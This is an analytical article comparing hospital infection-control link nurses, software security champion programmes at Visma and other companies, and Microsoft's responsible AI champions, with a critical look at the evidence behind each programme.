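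Link nurses cannot solve some problems by persuading colleagues. A department at one Chongqing hospital switched to a brand of hand sanitiser that did not fit the holders at the ends of the beds. Staff put the bottles on bedside tables instead, and use fell considerably. The link nurse understood the cause but listed it among the problems she might not be able to solve. Penalties can make matters worse. Another nurse complained that her hospital deducted points or money when routine tests found bacteria, which she thought would tempt people to falsify the results.

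Three papers in the 2019 review warn that colleagues of a visible link nurse may come to see infection control as that nurse's job and stop thinking about it themselves.

### What a ward loses when a link nurse leaves

When a link nurse leaves, the ward loses someone colleagues trust, along with some knowledge of infection control and a working relationship with the specialists. With so few training sessions a year, a successor may wait months to be trained and may take longer to build the same contacts. Some wards in the Amsterdam hospital had high staff turnover and were slow to replace their link nurses, and two papers in the 2019 review reported that turnover made it hard to keep enough trained people.

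The COVID-19 pandemic showed how closely the link-nurse role depends on the ward. Link nurses who stayed on their wards became more important, and colleagues came to them with questions about protocols that changed daily. Those who were moved to other wards lost sight of the role. One who went to help in intensive care kept a low profile there. Nobody discussed the link role, and she didn't think of it either. She had the same training, but her new colleagues had no reason to ask her for advice.

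Some Amsterdam wards appointed two link nurses to ensure continuity. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year and they leave independently, the ward loses both in only 4% of years (0.2 × 0.2). The real figure would be higher, because understaffing or a bad manager can drive both away. Even while both stay, each has someone on the ward to discuss plans with, which link nurses stressed in the interviews that they needed.

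The central team can be just as vulnerable to turnover. In half of the hospitals that answered the question, one infection-control practitioner was mainly responsible for the whole programme. Losing that person could affect every ward, whereas losing a link nurse leaves a gap in only one.

### Recommendations and the evidence for them

Published advice on link nurses agrees on most points. The Royal College of Nursing, which built its framework from two workshops in 2010, calls for a clear role, up-to-date knowledge and skill in teaching others, active support from ward managers and colleagues, and commitment from senior management, including regular reports to the board. Everyone in the role has the same duty to challenge poor practice, whatever their position. The College acknowledges that it is unclear which supporting conditions matter most.

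Dekker and colleagues reviewed the research on link nurses and found no study that showed which parts of a programme work best. An earlier, smaller systematic review of what helps and hinders link nurses found only ten studies, which Dekker and colleagues note varied widely in design and outcomes. Pan and colleagues cite that earlier review for the advice that link nurses need psychological skills as well as technical knowledge.

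The Dutch survey allows a rough check on three common recommendations. The table compares practitioners' ratings, from 1 to 10, of how well their programme achieved its goals. "Persuasion" here means training in getting colleagues to change how they work.

| Recommendation | Programmes that followed it | Median rating | Median rating of comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written role profile | 34 of 47 | 7 | 6 (no profile) | 0.22 |
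| Support from ward management | 32 of 45 | 7 | 6 (no support) | 0.09 |
| Training in infection control and persuasion | 21 of 48 | 7 | 6 (infection control only) | 0.41 |
| Training in infection control and persuasion | 21 of 48 | 7 | 5 (no training) | 0.03 |

Programmes with each feature got higher ratings than those without it, but the only statistically significant difference was between hospitals with training and the six without. The survey is too small to show that the other features make no difference. It also can't show that adding persuasion to ordinary training helps, although Dekker and colleagues emphasise that combination in their conclusions. The practitioners who gave the ratings had usually designed the training themselves.

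Later work has focused on strengthening programmes. In *Strategies to improve the implementation of infection control link nurse programmes* (Dekker, Jongerden and colleagues, 2022), an expert panel classified 19 barriers and used a standard tool to match them with strategies. Most barriers lay in the hospital's organisation and in how it introduced the programme. The top strategy was to "identify and prepare champions", which is slightly circular because link nurses are already champions. The study did not test any of the strategies.

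Dekker, Vis and colleagues (2026) worked with ten Dutch hospitals between October 2022 and May 2024. The group included 19 infection-control practitioners but only eight link nurses. Over eight half-day sessions, they wrote an adaptable role profile, a training guide and a set of strategies for making the role permanent. In the first of the three stages they describe, a specialist and a few nurses solve one problem on one ward. The hospital then formalises the role with a profile, training and action plans, and finally builds it into its regular structure. The researchers criticise the common "train and pray" approach, in which specialists teach link nurses and hope that practice on the wards will follow.

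Uptake was uneven. Some practitioners used the role profile to win support from managers, while one wanted to wait until all the materials were ready. Another agreed that specialists should give feedback on individual link nurses to management but said doing so did not fit the hospital's culture. Two of the ten hospitals were still rebuilding programmes that had declined during the pandemic. The project did not measure hygiene or infections, so its results concern how specialists worked and how confident they felt.

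The joint sessions did not continue after the project. Participants had valued them and suggested new topics, but many did not see themselves as the people to run them, and several had to consult their hospitals before committing to more. Similarly, most link nurses in the earlier interviews wanted more contact with link nurses on other wards but had not tried to organise it.

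## Security champions in an e-commerce company and a Norwegian software house

Like link nurses, developers who become security champions have to fit the role around their main job. Researchers have studied how champions cope in two companies. *Security Champions Without Support* (Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues, 2023) tracked what happened after a large e-commerce company with five software development teams appointed champions. The other company is Visma, a Norwegian software house with about 300 teams.

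### How SAMM scores security practice

Sasse and colleagues measured the teams' security practices with OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which grades how fully an organisation carries out a list of recommended activities. SAMM divides software security into five business functions, from governance to operations, and each function into three practices, such as threat assessment. Each practice has two streams of activities, and each stream has one activity at each of three levels. The questionnaire has one question per activity, or 90 in total (5 × 3 × 2 × 3).

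An activity scores 0 if nobody does it, 0.25 if the organisation does it for some teams or applications, 0.5 for half of them and 1 for most or all. Fucci, Alégroth and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating software security maturity using OWASP SAMM*, give the formula for one practice:

rating = (A₁ + B₁)/2 + (A₂ + B₂)/2 + (A₃ + B₃)/2

A and B are the answers in the two streams, and the small numbers are the levels, so a practice can score between 0 and 3. OWASP's *SAMM Scoring* gives the example of a team that has formally described how it builds some of its applications and knows which outside components most or all of them use. The team does none of the other four activities in the practice, so its score is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. The scores for business functions and the whole organisation are averages of the practice scores.

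One of the 90 questions is whether each development team has a champion, so appointing champions raises the score even before they have influenced any product. The table shows how much the score rises if a company goes from no champions to trained champions in every team and changes nothing else.

| Score (each from 0 to 3) | Gain from appointing champions |
|---|---|
| The stream that contains the question | 1.00 |
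| The practice | 0.50 |
| The business function | 0.17 |
| The whole organisation | 0.03 |

This built-in gain barely changes the overall score, so it cannot explain a large difference there. But it would raise the practice score by half a point out of three, which would look like real progress.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on who answers the questions. Fucci and colleagues tried SAMM at a company that makes a platform for payments and mobile banking. Each development team there has a "security master", in effect a champion, who is usually a developer with extra security training. Seventeen employees filled in the questionnaire. Seven people, three of whom had also filled it in, then discussed the company's practices for about three hours, and a researcher used their statements to complete the questionnaire again. The two methods gave similar scores for most practices but differed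 by a full point on threat assessment and on secure architecture. Testers rated one kind of security testing at level 2, while managers rated it at level 1 or lower. Developers, testers and managers tended to give high scores to the practices in their own area, so a champion who scores their own team may well be generous. In its *Assessment Guide*, OWASP accepts that teams may interpret the questions differently and recommends combining self-assessment with independent expert assessment.

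A low score isn't necessarily a failure. OWASP warns against "score chasing" and points out that 1.2 out of 3 may be exactly right for an organisation's risks. It suggests that each team set a target for every activity and measure how close it is:

percent to target = 1 − (sum of the gaps ÷ sum of the targets)

The team in the example set targets of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 for four activities, a total of 3.5. It meets one target and is 2.25 short on the other three combined, so it has reached 36% of the total.

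### Five teams, five champions

The adoption of secure practices varied widely between the e-commerce company's five teams. Appointing champions did not bring every team to the same standard, but the scores can't establish much more than that. Wide differences are common in software security. Fucci and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 20 Norwegian public-sector organisations, which carried out between nine and 87 of 112 recommended activities. Some of the company's teams may have been ahead before they had a champion. The teams may also have needed different levels of security, since a team that handles card payments has more reason to aim high than one that resizes product photos.

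Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the champions. Even a comparison group would have helped only a little with so few teams. Suppose the company had appointed champions in three of the five teams at random, and all three had then scored higher than the other two. If champions made no difference, this would still happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three teams from five. With five teams in each group, the probability that every team with a champion would outscore every team without one by chance would be 1 in 252.

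With only five teams, it is also hard to explain why they differed. In 15 interviews with champions and developers, Sasse and colleagues found that the champions varied in their knowledge of security and their commitment to the role. The most committed champions may have had the most secure teams, but five teams could show this only if a ranking by commitment matched a ranking by SAMM score almost perfectly. Five teams can be ranked in 120 different orders, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. With one pair of teams out of order, the probability of a match at least that good is already 4% (5 in 120), and with two pairs it is 12% (14 in 120).

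The interviews are more informative than the scores. All the champions said they lacked support from both the company's security experts and its management. Even the most committed said so, which makes the complaint hard to dismiss as an excuse. But because they all reported it, the lack of support cannot easily explain why some teams did better than others.

Sasse and colleagues conclude that secure development requires commitment from the whole organisation, including resources and support, and that appointing individuals is not enough. This is plausible, but testing it would require some champions with good support, and none of these champions felt they had it.

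Interviews at other companies also suggest that organisation is a bigger obstacle than ignorance. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), a study of the German software industry, counted 34 mentions of problems with processes and organisation, 32 of problems with the complexity of security, and only five of a lack of knowledge or staff. These counts are crude, partly because people may be reluctant to admit what they don't know. Still, extra training for champions would mostly address the category that interviewees raised least. *Caring Not Scaring* (Menges, Hielscher and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a workshop that trained apprentices as champions, and it too lists preparation and support that the organisation has to provide. Sasse also worked on that study, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

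### Visma's champions have a day a week on paper

Visma seems to have set up its programme more carefully. In 2020 it was a federation of around 145 companies with more than 11,000 employees, many of whom had joined through acquisitions. *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma* (Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen, 2020) describes how a central security team first tried to improve security only by imposing rules. The rules standardised how teams worked but changed behaviour unevenly. Visma therefore also had each team select at least one champion, whom it calls a "security engineer".

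Champions can generally spend 20% of their working time on security. Across 300 teams, that would equal at least 60 full-time jobs if every champion used all of it. Their tasks include assessing the product's security, connecting automated security checks to the system that builds the software, and checking flaws reported by outside hackers or found in the company's own simulated attacks.

The central team recommends choosing volunteers as champions. When nobody volunteered, managers appointed someone based on seniority or security experience. These appointed champions were still generally less interested in security or knew less about it, and the introduction to the role could overwhelm them. Volunteers tended to pick up the work on their own.

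New champions start by filling in a long questionnaire about their product, which teaches them many of the concepts. They can also join an online meeting every two weeks and a chat channel, though the central team reports low engagement with both. Visma's yearly training day for developers covers common web application weaknesses in the morning and a hacking exercise in the afternoon. Participants liked it but wanted to go deeper.

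Iovan and colleagues held nine two-hour sessions between July and October 2019, with 78 people in all, to find out how the programme was going. Champions and developers mostly met separately. Only some champions said they had enough time for security. In some teams, the champion or the manager could put security first, and the champion sometimes spent more than the allotted 20%, or one day a week, on it. Other teams had a long list of unfinished work or little say over their priorities, and used much less than the allotted time.

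Teams that gave security priority also scored higher on Visma's own four-level maturity index. This result is nearly circular, because teams get penalty points for not carrying out security activities, so those that spend more time on them are bound to score better. The index is a process measure and doesn't show whether these activities lead to fewer flaws.

Team size had mixed effects. In some small teams, one developer handled security on top of several other roles, while some larger teams appointed several champions and divided the work. But many of the small teams had more power to set their own priorities, perhaps because fewer people had to agree.

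Most champions seemed free to decide what was best for their own product's security, a freedom many link nurses lack on their wards. They wanted their managers to help get security tasks done sooner. A champion may know how to fix a weakness but be unable to get the fix into the next two weeks of work. Iovan and colleagues don't mention champions having formal authority to delay a release. In some locations, people asked their manager for permission even to attend the feedback session, and some managers wanted more details before they agreed.

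Participants also disagreed about whether champions should do all the security work themselves or help the whole team do it. Developers argued that everyone should take part, so that the team could set aside time for security when it planned its work. If champions do it all, colleagues may stop thinking about security, a risk that researchers also saw with link nurses.

Iovan and colleagues conclude that the sessions confirmed the programme works well, since participants found the activities useful and generally did not want to drop any of them. This is weak evidence, because two of the three researchers worked for Visma, the central security team organised the sessions, and few people will call an activity pointless in front of the colleagues who designed it. Some of the less flattering details are more informative. The organisers stopped holding sessions once participants had raised more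 topics than the central team could absorb. That team already knew about some of the problems but had not yet prioritised them, so it had a backlog much like the product teams'.

### Volunteers and appointees do different jobs

Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, later surveyed 73 champions at Visma and held 11 interviews. Volunteers and appointees differed notably in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. If the two groups do different work under one title, it is harder to measure what champions achieve, because an average over all teams with a champion may describe neither group. Visma had about 300 teams in 2020, each with at least one champion, so the 73 were probably no more than a quarter of its champions. The survey may also over-represent keen champions, who are more likely to answer questions about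 their role.

The champions also reported difficulties with onboarding, communication and training. Visma's central team had already agreed, after the 2019 sessions, to put together an onboarding package with a role description, a training plan and invitations to the right meetings and channels. *Project and book chapters*, Visma's list of research on the company, includes a 2022 master's thesis that applies theories of onboarding to the champions programme. Either the package fell short, or Visma always has new people to introduce to the role because it keeps acquiring companies.

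An earlier case study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (Jaatun and Cruzes, 2021), examines how to establish and maintain the role in agile teams, which plan and deliver software in short cycles. Such teams often give security activities low priority or don't see why those activities matter to the project. Jaatun and Cruzes therefore compare them to an innovation, which needs someone inside the team to promote it. They argue that all developers should know the basics of security, but that each team also needs one person to turn to when things get difficult.

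This comparison helps explain why a champion programme needs maintenance. An innovation that makes work easier may eventually spread by itself. Security work mostly doesn't make developers' work easier, so a team could go back to its old habits when the champion loses interest or leaves.

Cruzes is an author of all three Norwegian papers, and the same research grant supported the 2020 and 2021 papers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who had never worked together. According to *Empowerment to increase security*, she had used Visma as a field site for five years. Such long access does help in spotting persistent problems, such as onboarding.

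### A champion cannot rescue an unworkable rule

Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, argue that champions can promote a security policy only if people can follow it and still get their work done. More time and better support would not help a champion promote rules that stop people from doing their work. The researchers analysed 608 responses from employees of a large company, who chose between imperfect solutions to realistic dilemmas.

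One respondent described a no-win situation in which a person had to send data to a client but had no secure way to do it, so the only permissible option was not to send it. Another employee, in the operations division, said teams shared logins to certain systems because individual logins might not be working.

A champion would be right to tell that team to stop sharing logins, but it wouldn't help, because the team needs logins that work and only the people who run the system can provide them. The link nurse in Chongqing whose sanitiser bottles did not fit the holders was in the same position. Developers break rules for similar reasons. Fucci and colleagues cite interviews with 15 North American software teams, in which developers deliberately violated recommended practices to get features working.

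Becker and colleagues therefore want champions to question policy and negotiate workable solutions, as well as explain the rules to coworkers. About 40% of the employees they studied tended to rely on existing rules and systems, which is how most companies imagine a champion. Only 25% of these rule-followers added an optional comment to the survey, compared with 43% of employees who preferred to find their own solutions. A company that picks its most obedient employees as champions may thus hear the least about rules that don't work. But commenting is only a rough sign of willingness to speak up, and rule-followers may simply have had fewer objections.

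The mix of people also varied between divisions. Rule-followers made up about 63% of respondents in sales and services. In operations, 55% of those with the most active attitude to security were what Becker and colleagues call fatalists, who feel their own actions make little difference. The two divisions probably need different kinds of champion. A fatalist who understands the risks needs evidence that reported problems get fixed rather than another reminder of the policy.

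The survey covered employees in general at one point in time, not developers serving as champions, and Becker and colleagues did not test whether champions who question the rules end up with better ones. The logic still applies to software teams. If a company requires a two-day manual review of every change and a team releases ten changes a day, its champion can enforce the rule and stop work or let the team skip the review, and neither improves security. The champion can help only if the central team is willing to replace the rule, for example with an automated check for small changes and a manual review for risky ones.

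Visma's feedback sessions are fairly close to what Becker and colleagues recommend. The central team asked participants which security activities to keep, add, do more of or do less of, and later showed them the resulting projects. Some champions had felt that they only carried out policies written by the central team. After the sessions, Iovan and colleagues noticed that teams talked more about sensitive security problems and were more willing to ask for help, but the researchers did not measure either change.

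### Workload, authority and turnover

The champions in both companies wanted more support from management. At the e-commerce company they also felt let down by the security experts, whereas Visma's champions were broadly satisfied with the central team's resources. The contrast suggests that a central team can improve its own support more easily than it can persuade a product manager to delay a feature, though two companies are too few to prove it.

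SAFECode's *Putting a face to software security champions*, guidance from an industry group, recommends making the role a person's primary responsibility, ideally full-time or close to it. This would largely remove role overload, but Visma would need the equivalent of about 300 full-time people instead of 60. A full-time champion would also gradually become a specialist who sits with the team, and might lose some of the trust that comes from sharing its work.

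SAFECode also wants champions to be able to escalate problems to the security team and to management. This would do little for the e-commerce champions, who expected no backing from either. At Visma, champions had considerable technical freedom, but whether security work got done on time still depended heavily on the manager.

Turnover is harder to assess because Iovan and colleagues give no figures on how long Visma's champions stay in the role. They mention larger teams with several champions, where losing one would matter less than in a small team with only one.

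A company with a champions programme can gain extra champions through volunteering and lose champions to layoffs. In The Application Security Podcast's *Security Champions* (2026), Lisi Hocke, who came to security from software testing, describes joining a company with such a programme. Her team already had a champion, so she invited herself in, and the security team encouraged her to learn and was never condescending. Her team then had two people interested in security, the same protection some Amsterdam wards sought by appointing two link nurses. About three years later, layoffs affected her whole team.

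Hocke considers it crucial that people in a champions programme can raise uncomfortable subjects without fearing for their job or reputation. Layoffs can weaken that confidence even in the teams that survive them, because a champion who expects more layoffs has a reason not to hold up a release.

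## Whether security champions reduce software flaws

The e-commerce company and Visma both scored what their teams did about security, but neither score measures how many flaws ended up in the software. An often-repeated figure in favour of champions comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), Black Duck's much larger survey of 130 firms. In the 2023 edition, firms with security champions scored on average 25% higher than firms without them.

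Black Duck's summary presents this as a "measurable impact" of the decision to run a champions programme. The company admits in an appendix, 80 pages later, that it cannot tell cause from effect. That December, it repeated the figure and the word "impact" in an article on its website, without the caveat.

### What the 25% figure measures

A BSIMM score is the number of security activities a firm carries out, from a list of 126. The list includes hiring outsiders to attack the software, reviewing code with automated tools and setting up an internal website about security. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues et al., 2021) reports that assessors interview about 20 people at each firm, so a BSIMM score is probably harder to inflate than a score from a SAMM questionnaire that teams fill in themselves. But the assessors do not count flaws, so a firm that hires outside attackers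 gets the same point however many flaws they find.

The percentage also looks wrong. Black Duck reports that the 80 firms with champions averaged 13 more activities than the 50 without. Its counts for each activity add up to an average of about 46 per firm, so firms with champions carried out about 51 and firms without them about 38. Thirteen is 25% of 51 but 34% of 38, so firms with champions seem to score about a third higher. Black Duck apparently divided by the larger number instead of the smaller one.

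The measure itself creates a small part of the gap, because three of the 126 activities are creating a group of champions, training them and spotting new ones. Firms earned credit for these three activities 123 times. Even if all of those credits went to firms with champions, they would account for only about 1.5 activities per firm with champions, leaving a gap of more than 11 activities.

Some evidence suggests that security activities prevent harm. Weir, Migues and colleagues cite research by Kwon and Johnson on 2,386 healthcare organisations, in which those that invested in security before an incident had fewer later failures than those that invested after one. But that research did not look at champions, and nobody has shown that the extra activities in firms with champions are the ones that prevent harm.

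### Why committed firms may have both

A board that decides to take security seriously may hire testers, buy scanning tools and appoint champions in the same year. Having champions would then be correlated with high scores without the champions having caused them. The invented figures below show how large this correlation could be if 130 firms were split into two equal groups by their commitment to security and champions made no difference.

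| | Firms with champions | Firms without champions | Activities per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 committed firms | 60 | 5 | 56 |
| 65 other firms | 20 | 45 | 36 |
| Average activities | 51 | 38 | 46 |

These figures reproduce the whole BSIMM gap. The assumed difference of 20 activities between the groups is not extreme, since the real averages range from about 22 in the lowest-scoring fifth of firms to 73 in the highest.

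Money could have the same effect as commitment. BSIMM firms are mostly large, and Weir, Migues and colleagues found 55 of 107 named participants on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Central security groups still varied widely in size among the companies they analysed. The median group had six people, but a tenth of the groups had 35 or more.

The age of a firm's security programme matters too. Of the firms that Black Duck had assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of those on their first assessment. Eighteen firms had at least three assessments, and they added an average of 22 activities over about four and a half years, a bigger gain than the one associated with having champions. All 18 improved, although five still had no credit for a champions programme at the third assessment.

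Champions may well explain some of the gap. They run security tools, sort the results and answer colleagues' questions, and a firm without them might drop some of that work. Comparing firms of similar age, size and budget would help show how much of the gap champions explain. Black Duck publishes no such comparison, and outsiders can't easily make one because the raw data are confidential.

Later editions of the survey still count activities. Black Duck's 2025 datasheet, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, reports that 67 of 121 firms had created or expanded a group of champions. Information Security Buzz reports that 92% of top-scoring firms in the same edition had champions. The next edition, BSIMM16, documents 128 activities.

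### Four company programmes and what they measured

Unlike a survey of 130 firms, case studies can show how a programme works from the inside. *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs*, part of the OWASP Security Champions Guide, presents four case studies and counts three of the four as failures.

| Company | What champions got | What the company measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
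| 1 | A title and checklists, but no training or time | Nothing | The programme existed mainly on paper |
| 2 | Occasional training and certificates | Nothing | Overworked developers drifted away until it went inactive |
| 3 | Learning resources, events and awards | No metrics mentioned | It stalled when a few keen people left |
| 4 | Training for beginners and experts, and levels to progress through | Threat models, flaws found, training completed, developer effectiveness | It became a lasting part of the engineering culture |

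Company 3 is the clearest example of turnover ending a champions programme. Its awards raised motivation at first, but the programme depended on a few people, and nobody had written down how to replace them or what they knew. The company has since tried to restart it and still has trouble keeping champions. People also left Company 4, but its programme survived because its standard way of working did not depend on particular champions.

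OWASP's verdict on Company 4 is hard to check because the companies are anonymous and the guide gives no figures for any of the metrics. Three of the metrics are weak evidence of safety. The counts of completed training and threat models (lists of ways someone could attack a product) only measure activity, and OWASP does not explain how the company measured developer effectiveness. The number of flaws found "internally and externally" is the closest to a measure of outcomes. If "externally" means that customers or outside researchers found the flaws after release, a falling share of such flaws would be a good sign.

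We also can't conclude that measurement explains Company 4's success. The company chose champions for their interest, trained them at several levels and had them build security tools, and any of these could be the reason. OWASP may also have counted the programme as a success partly because it lasted.

Metrics can even hide a failure to fix known flaws. The UK Health Security Agency's *Security champions* (2025), a standard for software teams, rates a team green on one indicator if its champion is "named, trained and actively engaged", and green on a second if the champion attends security meetings at least monthly. Suppose a champion takes the course, goes to every meeting and asks the team to fix a login page that allows unlimited password guesses. If the product manager refuses and the page goes live, the team is still green on both indicators.

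The indicators can show when a programme is inactive, but they don't measure whether an active programme makes software safer. Company 1, whose champions had only a title, would have been rated amber, which means a champion is named but not involved. Company 3 would have turned red once its champions left. The standard also requires teams to give champions time, but neither indicator records how many hours they get.

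### Six hours of workshops for the whole team

Neither Black Duck nor OWASP compares flaws in teams with and without champions. Two studies of other ways to change developers' behaviour give some idea of how well champions would need to work to match those alternatives.

In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues trained whole teams instead of one person in each. They first interviewed 15 security specialists, most of whom implied that developers have to want security before they will work on it. They then ran about six hours of workshops over three months with one team in each of three organisations. The teams played a game about attacks, listed the threats to their own product, and met again to discuss progress.

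The workshops took little time, about 15 hours from the facilitator and between 24 and 58 hours from each team, counting everyone who attended. A champion given half a day a week would spend about 52 hours on security over the same three months.

The three teams responded very differently. At a company of about 50 people, developers added an automatic check for known weaknesses in the outside components they used. They also realised that their customers were competitors who might want to see each other's data, so they began checking who had permission to see what. A tiny non-profit that trains young people in software work tightened its laptop security and began listing threats at the start of a project. The team at a multinational made no identifiable improvement, mainly because its security practice was already good.

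A year after the first workshops, the researchers interviewed the leaders of the first two teams again. The small company still ran its component check, which had always found at least one problem. The company had stopped its regular study of common weaknesses because the schedule left no time to fix what developers found. The non-profit was teaching new students to assess threats. Only one of the original interviewees still worked at the multinational, and nobody answered the researchers' requests.

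The automated change lasted at the small company, but the one that needed developers' spare time did not. A champion might have kept the study sessions going, but probably could not have made room in the schedule for the fixes.

Weir, Becker and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that their work "proves" that such workshops can bring long-term improvement. They had no comparison group, relied on what the teams told them and did not count flaws, and they concede elsewhere in the paper that they cannot be certain the code became more secure. The lead researcher also invented the game and ran the workshops, so participants may have exaggerated the benefits out of politeness. The study is better evidence that a small amount of team training can start new habits, at least in teams with little security experience.

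### Bonus points for cleaner code

A reward might motivate developers more directly than a colleague's advice. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, May 2026) tested this in an experiment with 84 students at an Austrian university, who built Android games in 14 teams. The students could earn bonus points worth up to one full grade but received no money, although the paper's subtitle mentions "micropayments".

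Eight teams could earn the bonus by reducing the issues that three security scanners found in their code. The other six could earn it for general code quality. Both groups saw the security results, so the intended difference was only in what earned the reward. The course had three work periods, and the security bonus for each of the last two was

points = 10 × (1 − issues per line now ÷ issues per line last time)

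rounded to a whole number, with no penalty if the code got worse. A team that went from 0.10 issues per line to 0.06 would get 4 points. Every member of a team got the same bonus, which gave them a reason to help each other.

Over the whole course, the security teams had a median of 0.05 issues per line and the comparison teams had 0.08, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). But much of that difference existed at the first measurement, before any team could earn a bonus. The averages below come from a fuller statistical model in the paper, which separates the game's server from the app on the player's phone.

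| Code | Teams | Issues per line, first period | Issues per line, third period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Security bonus | 0.050 | 0.024 | 52% |
| Server | Comparison | 0.075 | 0.039 | 48% |
| Phone app | Security bonus | 0.122 | 0.095 | 22% |
| Phone app | Comparison | 0.185 | 0.125 | 33% |

From the first period to the third, the security teams improved slightly more than the other teams on the server and less on the app. Students knew from the start that security scans would count, so the prospect of a bonus may have made them more careful early on. Different teachers may also explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned whole course sections to each condition and only one of the four instructors taught both kinds of team. That difference was no longer significant in the fuller model.

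Rass and colleagues also see support for the bonus in the change in issues per line of server code, which averaged a ratio of 4.9 for the security teams and 2.7 for the comparison teams. By their definition, a ratio above 1 means the code got worse. Unless they inverted the ratio for this comparison, the result counts against the bonus, though the difference is not significant either.

Scanner issues are also an imperfect measure of safety. Some findings concerned general code quality, several scanners could count the same issue, and a harmless warning counted as much as a flaw that would let an attacker in. Teams could have planted issues early and removed them later for points, though the researchers saw no obvious sign of this. It is also unclear whether professionals would respond to money in the same way.

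### Why a good champion can make the numbers look worse

The experiment did check every team's code with the same scanners, which most champion programmes fail to do. When people look for flaws themselves, the number they report depends on how many flaws there are and how hard they look, and a champion is supposed to change both.

Suppose a team without a champion writes 100 flaws into each release, then finds and fixes 20 of them. In the table, which continues this invented example, the team still fixes every flaw it finds.

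| Release | Flaws written | Share found | Flaws reported | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No champion | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| New champion | 90 | 50% | 45 | 45 |
| Same champion a year later | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Champion who has stopped looking | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

Reported flaws more than double when the champion starts, while the flaws that reach users fall by almost half. Even a year later, the team reports more flaws than it did without a champion, but releases only a quarter as many. Judging champions by how few flaws their teams report would therefore favor those who have stopped looking.

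OWASP's *Security Champions - case study* follows a company with more than 15 development teams over four years. At first, team leaders picked the champions, who had to attend two hours of training a week and brought hardly any security problems to meetings. The programme's organiser thought they did not yet know enough to notice any. After the company switched to volunteers and practical workshops, champions noticed more problems during development. Champions later took over some approvals from the security team, which spared their own teams delays, and most teams then wanted a champion. The organiser concludes that security improved but gives no flaw counts. Reported problems could have risen even as security improved, because champions were noticing more of them.

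A company can reduce the detection problem by counting flaws that outsiders find after release. But that number also depends on how hard outsiders look, and would rise if the company started paying hackers to report flaws. Automated scanners run the same checks every time if the company keeps the same tools and settings, but they miss many design mistakes. Black Duck similarly says that a fall in flaws per line of code is good news only if testing has kept up with changes in the software.

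Planting known flaws gives a more direct estimate of the share of flaws a team finds. If reviewers catch five of ten planted flaws, they probably find about half of the real ones too, as long as the planted flaws are no easier to spot. If they also find 45 real flaws, the code probably has about 90 real flaws in all. The small company in the Lancaster study tried a rough version of this by asking a developer to secretly add security defects to the code. The developer disliked the job, and the exercise gradually stopped after colleagues accused someone of sabotage over a genuine mistake.

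## Microsoft: responsible AI champions and the ethics team it cut

Microsoft started a programme of responsible AI champions in 2020. It also had an Ethics and Society team then, with about 30 people who helped product designers think through the harm a product might do. By the end of March 2023 Microsoft had cut the team, while the champions programme was growing. Both were meant to turn the company's principles into better products, so what happened to them gives some idea of which kind of work a company keeps when it is in a hurry.

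### From the company's president to the champions

Microsoft's central team, the Office of Responsible AI, has existed since 2019 and writes the company's rules. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, a May 2023 post, chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton explained that Microsoft had learned that a single team or discipline would not meet its objectives, so it gave people in every core business group a share of the work. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the resulting structure.

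| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Council | Senior executives, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott | Meets every quarter to oversee progress |
| Responsible AI vice presidents | A senior executive in each division | Answer for their group's compliance and sit on the Council |
| Division leads | A manager in each division | Run the process and keep the vice president informed |
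| Lead champions | One or more in each organisation within a division | Guide the other champions and pass on new rules |
| Champions | Employees with another job | Advise teams, review assessments and escalate problems |

The vice presidents are accountable for whether their groups follow the rules, and the champions advise. Microsoft wrote in an older description of the role that champions focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". They help teams apply the rules, warn leaders about unintended harm and pass difficult questions upwards. They do this in addition to a full-time role, and Microsoft doesn't give a number of hours for it. Visma's security champions nominally have one day a week.

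Senior leaders choose champions from their own organisations, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The company trains the champions, and they train their colleagues. Microsoft had over 140 champions at the end of 2023, about a third of whom (more than 50) had joined that year. It does not say how many left, so it is unclear how much the programme grew.

A company of Microsoft's size has far more than 140 product teams, so most of its champions probably serve several teams. At Visma, by contrast, each of about 300 teams had its own champion. A shared champion knows each product less well but depends less on any one product manager.

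### One assistant's path to release

Microsoft describes how the process works in Microsoft Digital, its own IT division, which had more than 80 AI projects under way. One of them is an assistant that tells employees what the campus restaurants are serving. Microsoft does not describe that assistant's review, so the example below follows the real steps with invented answers from the engineers.

The engineers first register the assistant in an internal workflow tool during the design phase. They enter a title, a description and their division, and name the champion who should review the project. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the product outside the company, trigger further requirements. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees across the company now answer a few factual questions, and the system automatically assigns the requirements that fit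 the level of risk.

Suppose the engineers answer that the assistant only reads out menus. An employee with a nut allergy might still ask it whether the curry is safe. Microsoft requires a stricter check, called a Sensitive Uses review, if foreseeable use or misuse of a system could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights, or affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, such as access to health care. A champion who thinks of the allergy question could get the assistant into that review. The engineers' first answers largely determine how closely anyone examines the system later, so a champion can probably do the most good at this stage.

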